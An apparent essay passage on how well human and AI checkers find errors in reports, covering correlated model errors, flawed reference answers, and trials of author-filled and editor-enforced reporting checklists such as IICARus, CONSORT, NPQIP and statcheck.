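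Omissions are hard for AI models too. Litvak's test included seven planted errors that no system found, and all seven were deletions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about these, since researchers who measure many things and report only the successes can make a chance result look like a discovery.

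An AI checker can also miss errors and still give convincing evidence that it checked. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers took a table of information from published documents and deliberately swapped two columns and some rows, which put wrong information in 40 cells. They then asked a language model to review the table. It confirmed all 40 cells as correct and gave a page number for each. A page number in a record normally suggests that somebody opened the document. If the checker is an AI, the record should also include the passage itself, which a person can compare with the claim in seconds.

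Checkers also raise false alarms, which detection rates don't measure. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-5-based checker for AI research papers. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in published papers, or 83.2%. It also found 60% of 90 errors the researchers had planted. The legal checker was much less precise. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 55.0% and a detection rate of 84.4%, which together imply that only about four in 10 of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in their test were false. A typical brief would have fewer false citations, so an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

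An analyst has to sort the flags and may dismiss correct ones. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not assess whether the other comments were correct. If the analyst wrongly dismisses a quarter of the correct flags, a detection rate of 71% falls to 53%. A record should therefore include each rejected flag and the reason for rejecting it.

### Errors that fool two checkers

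Two checks should find more errors than one check. If each finds 60% of the errors and they miss errors independently, 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, so together they find 84%. But an error that looks plausible to one checker often looks plausible to the other, and then the second check adds less.

With a correlation of φ between their misses, the share that both miss is:

0.4 × 0.4 + φ × 0.4 × 0.6

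*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI models that judged product labels for online shops, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. If missed errors in a report correlated to the same degree, two checkers from one family would find about 71% of the errors between them, and two from different families about 76%. A second model from another developer would be worth having, but it would add 16 points to the detection rate instead of the 24 it would add if the two models missed errors independently.

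In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the models' errors were so strongly correlated that their nine votes contained as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be debatable, since people disagreed about many of the items. But across three sets of items, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure of independence, while the models scored between 2.2 and 2.5.

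Kohli's panel was barely more accurate than its best member (72.0% against 71.8%), while pooling all 11 systems in Litvak's study raised the number of errors detected from 71 to 93. These results are compatible because Kohli counted majority votes, while Litvak counted an error as found if any system flagged it. Pooling keeps errors that only one model flagged, but it also keeps every model's false alarms. A consultancy looking for errors should probably pool the flags from different models and have a person sort them. Running the same model again is less useful. Litvak ran each of the general models three times and found no additional errors.

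Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the child's ketoacidosis, so a colleague who read the same draft would probably have missed it too. Having that colleague read the child's symptoms before seeing the AI's reply would be a more independent check than a second reading of the draft.

### When the AI is right and the reference is wrong

A detection rate is unreliable if the answer key used to measure it contains errors, as some do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and graded them against solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

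Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of exercises from public sources. They attributed four to the model and the other 148 to faults in the question, the reference solution or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

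Both groups re-examined answers that the key had marked wrong. If a model made the same error as the key, its answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high. Older documents are not a safe reference either. Liu and colleagues' checker found several wrong citations in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models existed.

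When an AI checker disagrees with the yearbook about claim 112, the analyst should first record a disagreement. The yearbook may have a misprint, or the trade association may have revised the figure later. The entry "AI flag rejected, yearbook has 11%" is weaker than one that also says the analyst looked at the association's latest data.

### What a reader needs to estimate the detection rate

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, propose a yes-or-no variable for each claim that records whether people have completed the verification it requires. They want the checks to suit the claim, such as a bibliographic check for a citation or a mathematical check for a calculation, and they say that a "yes" doesn't guarantee the claim is true. But a reader who sees only the "yes" can't tell whether the checks find 30% or 90% of errors.

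For each claim or group of claims, the record should give the kind of check, what the checker compared the claim with, and whether the checker saw the AI's answer first. For an AI checker, it should also give the model and version, the instructions, the files and databases it could use, and what a person did about each problem it flagged. A client could then use the most similar experiment to estimate the share of errors the check found. That estimate would be low for "two partners read the report", perhaps a third for each partner, and much higher for "an analyst looked up all 40 citations and copied the supporting passages".

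Those would still be rough guesses, because most experiments on human checkers come from medicine and most on AI checkers use research papers. The consultancy could measure its own rate by planting errors in a copy of the draft. If the checker finds six of 10 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. A useful estimate needs more than 10 errors, or results pooled over several reports. The planted errors should also resemble the ones AI models make. Litvak doesn't know how closely the 100 errors planted in the psychology papers match natural ones.

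Two analysts can estimate how many errors remain without planting any. Suppose one finds six errors, the other finds five in the same claims, and three are on both lists. The first analyst found three of the second's five, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of about 10 errors. Together they found eight, so about two remain in the claims they checked. If both analysts tend to miss the same errors, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of what remains too low. The calculation also fails if the second analyst has seen the first one's list, so the record has to keep the two lists separate and show when each analyst finished.

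## Reporting checklists that authors fill in themselves

One reason to keep a verification record is that filling it in may prompt better checking. Journals have been testing a similar idea for years by asking authors to fill in reporting checklists. These checklists cover how researchers carried out and described a study, while a verification record covers how somebody checked a report. Both rely on busy people answering questions about their own work. Papers improve very little when a journal requests the checklist and nobody acts on the answers.

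### The trial at PLOS ONE

The best test of such a request is the randomised trial IICARus, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019). It studied 1,689 manuscripts on live-animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. For 845 chosen at random, the journal emailed the authors to request a completed ARRIVE checklist giving the page where the manuscript covered each item. The other 844 went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know that a trial was under way.

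The email told authors that their manuscript could not advance without the checklist, but the journal went ahead anyway if they ignored both the email and a reminder. Most authors complied, and only 31 of the 332 manuscripts that the journal accepted from this group lacked a checklist. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a manuscript belonged to, scored these 332 manuscripts and the 340 accepted from the other group on 38 subitems of the checklist. The main outcome, the share of manuscripts that met every applicable subitem, was zero in both groups.

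This outcome was almost inevitable. If authors had a 90% chance of reporting each of 38 subitems, independently, fewer than 2% of manuscripts would report all of them. The median manuscript in the usual-practice group reported 36.8% of the subitems. Even if the checklist had doubled that figure, the main result would almost certainly still have been zero.

The results for particular details are more informative:

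| Detail in the manuscript | Usual practice | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Husbandry, such as food and hours of light | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Animals excluded from the analysis | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Whether those measuring the results knew which animals had which treatment | 18.8% | 19.2% |

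Only the improvement in husbandry was statistically significant after Hair and colleagues allowed for testing 38 subitems. The rise in reporting of random assignment comes from an analysis they hadn't planned. On its own, a 12-point gap would rarely arise by chance, but it was one of many comparisons. In the planned analysis, most of this gap disappeared because a manuscript had to cover both random assignment and blinding to pass a single subitem, which is the all-or-nothing problem on a smaller scale.

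Across the whole checklist, reporting was higher in the checklist group for 29 subitems, lower for six and the same for three. The median rose to 39.5%, or about one extra subitem per manuscript. The request therefore probably had a small effect on many details. The trial could not confirm these effects individually because it was only large enough to detect big changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. But the median time in the editorial office rose from six days to nine.

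Reporting of husbandry may have improved most because the details are easy to add and don't make the study look worse. A laboratory can look up its lighting schedule in a minute, whereas an author who writes that nobody blinded the assessors gives reviewers a reason to doubt the results. Hair and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, analysts filling in a consultancy's form would mostly record details that are easy to supply and don't reflect badly on their work, and would seldom enter "not checked".

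The trial also could not show whether a form can improve the work itself, because the authors had finished their experiments before the email arrived. The email could change only what they wrote about those experiments.

### Better-fitting lists and journal policies

Perhaps the authors needed a checklist that fitted their study. CONSORT has extensions for particular designs, such as cluster trials, in which researchers assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. Some authors have to combine several lists. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) tested a website that combined the lists automatically. Forty-six journals sent authors to the site when they asked for revisions. All of these journals recommended CONSORT but did not require a completed form.

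The site randomised 324 manuscripts. Authors in one group got a tailored checklist and a tool for drawing a diagram of how patients moved through the trial. The others got only the diagram tool. Hopewell and colleagues excluded 127 manuscripts, mostly because they didn't report randomised trials, although the instructions to journals had been clear. In the remaining 197, authors with the checklist reported 51% of the items assessed and the others reported 47%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 10 points, which rules out the 15-point improvement Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for.

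Comparisons between journals look more favourable. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane systematic review of medical evidence that covered 50 evaluations and 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.8 times as likely to describe how the researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments, and 1.6 times as likely to explain the sample size.

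However, none of the 50 evaluations was randomised, and journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or more experienced authors. "Endorsement" could mean anything from a supportive editorial to a compulsory form. Turner and colleagues couldn't find out which journals enforced the checklist, so their results may combine the effects of requesting it and enforcing it.

A journal that supports a reporting checklist could easily take credit for a general improvement. Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018), in *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, scored 236 papers about anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare from 2009 and 2015, before and after the ARRIVE guidelines were published. In five journals that mention ARRIVE in their instructions to authors, the average paper fully reported 55.3% of items in 2009 and 60.5% in 2015. In two journals that don't mention it, the figure rose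 from 51.8% to 60.2%. The guidelines may have helped authors in both groups, since anyone can read them, but the journals' support made no visible difference.

### Prompts during writing

The largest improvement came from a classroom experiment reported in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015). Each of 41 master's and doctoral students got the protocol of a different real medical trial and had four hours to write the methods section. For three of the section's six parts, chosen at random, a tool called COBWEB showed the CONSORT item above the text box, with a list of the details to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, students had only the text box.

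Assessors looked for details that the researchers had listed in advance, without knowing which parts had been written with the tool's prompts. The average score was 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7). Scores for describing the trial's design improved from 2.7 to 8.1, and scores for describing randomisation improved from 4.6 to 8.4. The scores for blinding and outcomes, which were above 6 without the tool, hardly changed.

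Some of this gain comes from the tool asking for much the same details that the assessors counted. The students' prompted sections also scored higher than the published papers about the same trials (7.1 against 5.4), but that comparison favors the students, because they earned credit for writing that a detail was missing from the protocol and the assessors knew which texts were the published ones. Still, the experiment shows that people leave out much of the information in front of them unless reminded, and that a specific reminder can get them to include a good part of it.

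A later trial found that working researchers have other things to do. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, recruited 130 lead authors who were starting to write up a health study. Half received a Word template that listed the items from the relevant guideline under each heading and linked to examples. The other half received general advice and a recommendation to use the guideline. Both groups could expect free feedback from reporting experts on the finished manuscript.

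Only 37 usable manuscripts came back. Authors with the template fully reported 57% of the items and the others 50%, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 18 percentage points, so the template may have helped considerably or not at all. An effect as large as COBWEB's seems unlikely, though the two studies scored completeness differently. Many authors may not have used the guidance. Only 10 of the 18 manuscripts from the template group and 8 of the other 19 stated that the authors had used the recommended guideline.

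*The PRISMATIC project*, a protocol for research on systematic reviews, describes a similar trial of tailored templates. Its investigators plan to ask all participants for a manuscript after 10 months, whether or not they have submitted it to a journal. This might reduce the losses that made the 2025 result so uncertain.

### Completed forms and the papers they describe

A completed checklist may also fail to reflect what the paper reports. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, randomly selected 12 trials from three journals that publish authors' completed checklists. Six of the trials needed an extension of the CONSORT checklist, and none of their authors had used one. For the other six, they compared the checklist with the published paper on six core items and found complete agreement for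 only one paper.

Blanco and colleagues applied a strict standard, counting a partial mismatch if the information was in a different part of the paper from the one on the form. The forms dated from the original submission, so authors may have moved the information later at reviewers' request. Six papers are also far too few to estimate how often forms are wrong. But some of the gaps were substantial. In one paper, a nurse "randomly opened a preformed envelope" containing the treatment, which doesn't explain how anyone decided what went into each envelope. The authors may have sincerely believed that this answered the question about how they generated the random sequence.

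Authors' own accounts of using a checklist are just as hard to rely on. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021), in *GoodReports*, examined 20 manuscripts before and after their authors filled in a checklist while preparing to submit them to *BMJ Open*. The share of required methods items rose from 57% to 60%. Only five manuscripts gained any methods information, and one of them accounted for six of the 11 additions. Yet in the researchers' survey of GoodReports website users, 198 of 267 (74%) said they had changed their manuscript after using the site. The survey covered different people, who may have edited sections that the assessors didn't read, but the gap between what authors said and what assessors found is still wide.

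The website did seem to get more checklists completed. *BMJ Open* had to ask 14% of the authors who had used the associated manuscript checker for a missing checklist, compared with 30% of the others. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that a journal could get many more checklists completed while its papers stayed almost as incomplete as before.

A bare statement of compliance is weaker still. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, reviewed 250 animal studies from 2018 with authors at Danish universities. Eighteen contained a statement of compliance with ARRIVE, but none of these came close to full compliance, and only three included a checklist.

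### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning conferences have gone further than most journals by making the forms compulsory and sometimes publishing them. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. Authors answer yes, no or "NA" to questions such as whether the paper reports error bars, and justify each answer in one or two sentences. The conference asks reviewers to consider the answers, which they can see, according to instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

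The position paper *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who invented their results could still answer yes to every question on the NeurIPS form. It argues that the form "verifies intention, not execution". This is fair, though the form could still help honest authors who forget things, and they are probably the majority.

Answers from another conference suggest that many authors give the form little attention. EMNLP published the checklists of all papers accepted to its main track and a secondary track in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these checklists. Authors who answer no to a question that applies to their paper are supposed to explain why. In the main track, 44.9% of these explanations were empty or at most ten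 words long. On the question about disclosing AI assistants, 324 answers were no, and 44% of those had explanations this short.

Length is a crude measure, since "we used no human participants" is a complete answer in five words and a long answer can be evasive. Contradictions are harder to excuse than short answers. In 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered no to a general question and yes to one that depended on it. For example, an author might report using no datasets or software but also report documenting them. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 6% of checklists. A simple script could have caught these errors before submission.

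Authors who answer yes must cite a section of the paper, much as authors in IICARus were asked for page numbers. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who claimed to discuss the risks of their work cited a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. One checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, so a reviewer would have to reread most of the paper to check the answers.

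Authors may also have a reason to answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study in which Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 submissions to conferences in the same field. Some authors gave the same answer to every question, and papers with more yes answers were accepted more often. Better papers may simply earn more yes answers, but an author who sees the pattern has little reason to answer no. This is a serious problem for verification records, where an honest "not checked" is one of the most useful entries.

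None of this shows whether the papers would have been worse without the checklist, because every author had to fill it in. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, let NeurIPS authors use GPT-4 to compare their checklist answers with their manuscripts before submission. Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant, and over 70% of the 78 responses to a survey afterwards reported plans to revise the paper or the checklist. This study had no comparison group either, and the *GoodReports* survey is a reason to be careful with such replies.

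When authors used the assistant twice on the same paper, their justifications tended to get longer, and some had probably added useful detail. But Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could get a more lenient assessment by having an AI rewrite their justifications, so a fuller checklist answer doesn't guarantee a better paper.

### Why the results differ

Researchers have suggested that forms work better when authors see them early, when they are short and clear, and when somebody reads them. The four randomised trials differ in several of these ways at once:

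| Trial | When authors got help | What they got | Comparison group | Difference in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IICARus (Hair and colleagues) | At submission | A standard checklist | No request | About one subitem in 38 |
| WebCONSORT (Hopewell and colleagues) | At revision | A tailored checklist and a diagram tool | The diagram tool | 4 points out of 100, possibly none |
| COBWEB (Barnes and colleagues) | While writing, in a supervised session | Detailed prompts and examples | An empty text box | 2.1 points out of 10 |
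| Article templates (Struthers and colleagues) | Early in writing | Prompts and links to examples | A recommendation to use the guideline | 7 points out of 100, possibly none |

Timing is the most popular explanation. Adding a paragraph to a draft is easier than reopening a manuscript that all the co-authors have approved, and COBWEB, the clearest success, was used during writing. But COBWEB also had better explanations than WebCONSORT and a captive group of students. The trial of article templates doesn't show whether timing matters, because both groups got their documents at the same stage. A proper test would give the same prompts to half the participants at the start of writing and to the other half at submission, and none of the four trials did this.

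Filling in the form late may also matter less for checking than for research methods. Researchers can't randomise mice after an experiment is over, but an analyst who finds an empty box beside a claim can still check the claim against its source, if the deadline allows. The analyst would have to record any checks made weeks earlier from memory, though.

The number of items may be an obstacle, but none of these trials tested its effect separately. Hopewell and colleagues suspect that their combined checklist overwhelmed authors, and Hair and colleagues recommend focusing on a few important items. Among *GoodReports* users who gave the site a lower rating and chose a reason, 39% said the checklist was too long. The market report's record would be far longer, with seven entries for each of 200 claims, or 1,400 in total, compared with 38 subitems in ARRIVE. Limiting the full record to the 30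 claims behind the launch decision would reduce that to 210 entries.

Even experts struggle with unclear wording. In IICARus, trained assessors agreed no better than chance on whether a manuscript specified its unit of analysis, meaning what the researchers counted as one observation. In the trial of article templates, two specialists needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to settle their disagreements. Blanco and colleagues recommend deleting "If done" from the start of a CONSORT item on blinding, because authors could take it as permission to say nothing when they hadn't blinded anyone.

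COBWEB's prompts dealt with some of this by spelling out what vague items meant. For a surgical trial, for example, writers were asked for details of the anaesthesia and of care before and after the operation, instead of just a description of the treatment. Barnes and colleagues tested COBWEB only as a whole, so we don't know how much the wording contributed. The CONSORT studies here also used versions of the checklist older than Hopewell, Chan and colleagues' *CONSORT 2025 statement*, and later wording may work better.

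An analyst who only confirmed that the yearbook exists could easily answer yes to "Did you verify the citation?" in a verification record. "What figure does the cited page give?" is harder to answer without opening the page. The second question seems a sensible choice even without evidence from a trial, because it is no harder to ask and another person can check the answer.

The remaining explanation is that authors take a form less seriously when they expect nobody to compare it with the paper. IICARus couldn't test this because nobody made that comparison in either group. In the trial of article templates, both groups expected feedback from experts, so that trial couldn't isolate the effect of being read either. In a follow-up survey, though, all 18 respondents who had received the feedback before submitting to a journal said they had changed their manuscript. Self-reports are weak evidence,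 but this explanation, unlike the others, has been tested directly in trials where reviewers or editors act on what they find in the checklist.

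## Reporting checklists enforced by editors, reviewers and software

In IICARus and similar trials, having authors fill in a checklist improved papers very little when nobody compared the checklist with the paper. The evidence for enforcement is more encouraging, but the best trial is small, and the results depend a lot on who makes the comparison.

### Expert requests at BMJ Open

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. All reported randomised trials, had gone out for peer review, and came with a completed CONSORT checklist. For 12 manuscripts, Blanco, a PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, used the completed checklist to find where the manuscript covered eight core items, then listed what was missing, with examples of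 good reporting. The editor sent this list to the authors with the ordinary reviews. The other 12 had ordinary peer review only.

The requests were specific. One asked authors to state who was blinded and not just call the trial double-blind. Two assessors, who didn't know which manuscripts had received the extra report, then counted how many of the eight items each manuscript reported adequately:

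| Average number of items out of eight | Expert's report | Ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Original submission, all manuscripts | 4.35 | 4.85 |
| After review, with estimates for rejected manuscripts | 7.01 | 5.68 |
| After review, revised manuscripts only | 7.45 | 5.90 |

After adjustment for the original scores, the expert's report added 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine revised manuscripts in that group reached the full score of eight. In the other group, only three improved, and none of those reached eight. The first row of the table is also evidence about forms that authors fill in themselves, because every author had completed the checklist, yet the manuscripts adequately reported little more than half of the core items.

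The journal rejected three manuscripts from each group, so these had no final score. Blanco and colleagues gave each one a final score of eight minus its original score, so a manuscript that started with two items counted as having six. They reasoned that a journal does well to reject a badly reported trial. This is a fair way to judge an editorial policy, but it credits manuscripts with improvements that nobody made. The scoring doesn't explain the result, though, because the difference between the groups is larger (1.75 items) without the rejected manuscripts. The benefit disappears only if the three rejected manuscripts in the expert's group would not have improved at all and the three in the other group would have become perfect, which is very unlikely.

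A more serious limitation is that the trial tested one expert at one journal. Blanco and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines. They describe the effect of that review as slightly positive but smaller than the investigators had expected.

The expert needed 87 minutes per manuscript on average, or about an hour for each additional item reported. Manuscripts that were more complete at the start didn't take less time. The extra requests don't seem to have put authors off, since all of them returned their revisions on time. But editors are busy, and those at *BMJ Open* occasionally sent trial manuscripts to reviewers without the CONSORT checklist that the journal already required.

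### The checklist at the Nature journals

In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring authors to complete a checklist when revising life-science papers. Authors had to indicate whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and where the manuscript described them. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), usually known as NPQIP, compared 219 articles from before the change with 224 from after it. It also matched these with 436 articles on similar topics from other publishers. Trained assessors scored copies with the dates, authors and journal names removed.

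The main outcome was the share of articles on animal experiments that covered all four of random assignment, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. It rose from none of 203 articles to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, it was one of 164 before and one of 189 after.

An article could comply by reporting that the researchers had not taken a precaution, so the table counts articles that reported taking a precaution separately from those that addressed the subject in any way.

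| Animal experiments | Nature journals before: precaution reported | Nature journals after: precaution reported | Nature journals after: subject covered | Other journals after: subject covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, with the method | 1.8% | 11.2% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 4.0% | 22.8% | 63% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 2.0% | 14.8% | 64% | 3% |
| Excluded animals | 13.9% | 30.7% | 31% | 12% |

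Most of the improvement came from authors who admitted that they hadn't taken the precaution. After the change, fewer than a quarter of the articles reported blinding, but more than half of the rest included a statement about it. Many authors will apparently give an unflattering answer when a journal requires one. This is encouraging for verification records, which are of little use if analysts never write "not checked". But authors may have found it easier to be frank because they were already revising the paper and acceptance was in sight, so an analyst whose client hasn't paid yet may be less frank.

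The rise in reported blinding, from 4.0% to 22.8%, could mean that more researchers blinded their experiments or that more of them mentioned it. The second explanation seems more likely for most of these papers, because the researchers saw the checklist after doing most of the work.

Full compliance was 16.4%, far below the journals' target of 80%. The measure is all-or-nothing, like the main outcome in IICARus, so a paper had to cover all four subjects to count. If the subjects were independent, authors would need to cover each one about 94% of the time to reach the target. The main obstacle was the reporting of excluded animals. The checklist also did not improve the reporting of several other details. For example, authors were no more likely to make their computer code available, though few papers involved any. For laboratory experiments without live animals, full compliance was only 3.3%.

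NPQIP wasn't randomised, so something else at the Nature journals could have caused the improvement. Editors and reviewers probably paid more attention to reporting once the policy was in place, with or without the form. The matched articles rule out a general trend across biology, but they came from 198 journals, few of which resemble *Nature*. The assessors also disagreed fairly often; their median agreement across the questions was 82%.

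The researchers also don't know how strictly the editors enforced the form, because they never saw the completed checklists. Where a paper fell short, its authors may have left the item blank and the editors may have let it through, or the editors may have accepted an answer that the assessors considered inadequate. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which required no such form. It supports the same conclusion, but it can't separate the form's effect from the editors' either.

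*Nature* also asks for a new checklist with every revision, to reflect any experiments added since the last one. That would be a good rule for verification records too. In their 2018 study of completed checklists, Blanco and colleagues similarly suggested that authors update the form's page numbers before publication, which would remind editors to look at the final text. They worried that a completed form might otherwise reassure editors who hadn't checked it against the text.

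### Peer reviewers

Peer reviewers already read each manuscript, so asking them to look for missing details could save the expert's 87 minutes. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. For half of the manuscripts, reviewers got an extra email that listed and briefly explained ten important and often poorly reported items. It told them to ask the authors for anything missing.

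The reminders made no clear difference. In 243 reports of medical trials published in seven journals, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they hadn't (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points). In 178 published protocols (plans for trials), the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.

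For comparison, the expert at *BMJ Open* improved reporting by about 18 percentage points (confidence interval 4 to 32). The intervals overlap slightly, so the two approaches could have the same small effect, but the expert very probably did better.

Speich and colleagues offer several explanations. Reviewers are unpaid and busy, and they may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do. Some may have missed the email, since it arrived separately from the journal's usual instructions. Others may have asked authors for the details and been ignored. Readers can't tell from the published papers which of these happened. Speich and colleagues also describe a trial by Jones and colleagues in which reviewers were given the main outcome that the researchers had registered in advance. This didn't make the published papers match their registrations more often.

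Inexperienced reviewers can do much better if they have to answer specific questions. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 students and junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed a short online course and assessed one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that splits CONSORT items into precise yes-or-no questions. COBPeer uses the same approach as COBWEB, the writing tool that helped students report trials more fully. Reviewers also checked whether the researchers had switched the main outcome from the one in the trial's public registration.

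Experienced systematic reviewers decided which parts of each manuscript were really inadequate. Chauvin and colleagues then compared the beginners with the journals' own reviewers, who had assessed the same manuscripts in the normal way:

| | Beginners with COBPeer | The journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items that they flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Adequate items that they wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
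| Switched outcomes that they flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes that they wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The journals' reviewers raised concerns about adequate items slightly more often than about incomplete ones, so their comments barely helped editors find the gaps. This judgment is a little unfair, because nobody had asked the reviewers to go through a list, and Chauvin and colleagues counted any item a reviewer didn't mention as approved.

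The beginners also raised many false alarms. If four of a paper's eight CONSORT areas were incomplete, they would flag about 3.4 of those four and 1.6 of the four complete ones, so roughly a third of their requests would be unnecessary. Some of these false alarms arise because COBPeer treats an area as incomplete if any detail is missing, whereas the experts objected only if the gap would seriously hinder a systematic review. The false alarms are probably worth accepting, since an author may need to add only a sentence in response to an unnecessary request.

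Chauvin and colleagues tested whether reviewers found the gaps, but not whether authors then filled them. The *BMJ Open* trial suggests that many would if an editor asked them to. COBPeer generates the list of missing details automatically, and the beginners using it were asked to spend no more than 30 minutes on a manuscript, though nobody timed them. A journal could get much of the benefit of an expert in perhaps a third of the time, but someone would have to test the tool and the editor's request together. For the market report, a junior analyst with a list of precise questions may be a better checker than a partner who has agreed to look it over.

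### Recomputing the p-values

The checks described so far looked mainly for missing information, but software can also test whether the numbers in a paper are consistent. *statcheck* does this for statistical tests in psychology. A typical result has a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the amount of data) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so statcheck can recalculate it. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.2 and p = .01, statcheck calculates that p should be about .036 and flags the result. It treats the error as more serious if the correct p-value falls on the other side of .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

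Such errors are common. In earlier work, statcheck's co-creator Michèle Nuijten found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of the articles with statistical results, according to the host who interviews her in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*. Nuijten says reviewers could spot these errors from the printed numbers but generally don't.

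Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared two psychology journals that added statcheck to their peer review with two similar journals that didn't, before and after the change. They examined more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck, and so did the serious ones that affected significance. The journals weren't chosen at random, and editors who adopt such a tool may be stricter in other ways. Nuijten and Wicherts call the evidence preliminary.

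Unlike the checklist studies, this one measured errors, but only a narrow kind. It probably counted them with statcheck itself, in which case an author could also remove an error from the count by reporting the result in a format the software can't read.

That would be easy, because statcheck recognises results only if authors write them in full and in the standard style of the American Psychological Association. It misses a result that has a semicolon in place of a comma, and it usually can't read tables. According to estimates on its website, it finds about 60% of the tests in typical psychology journals and classifies 96.2% to 99.9% of those correctly. Even with that accuracy, it could miss a large share of the errors. If 10 of 100 results are inconsistent, an accuracy of 96.2% means about four wrong classifications, and all four could be inconsistent results that statcheck missed.

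*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) concludes from these gaps that nobody should use the tool, even as a spellchecker for statistics. That goes too far, because the program is free and takes a second to run. A check with 60% coverage is useful as long as the record doesn't call it a check of all the statistics. An editor who reads "statcheck found no errors" needs to know how many results the program checked, and its output lists them.

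A flag also doesn't show which number is wrong. Nuijten gives the example of an author who types a t-value of 1.5 instead of 10.5. The recalculated p-value would be very different from the reported one, even though the conclusion is sound. Reporting a p-value of .06 as below .05 looks like a trivial error but might be a deliberate attempt to get published. Someone has to check the original analysis to find out.

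### Running the authors' code

A paper's numbers can be consistent with each other even if nobody can reproduce the analysis. Some journals therefore run the authors' code on their data and compare the output with the paper. Under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, a data editor helps authors comply and assesses whether they have, partly by running these checks. Trained undergraduates do most of the work, after the journal has conditionally accepted a paper but before publication, when authors have a strong reason to fix problems.

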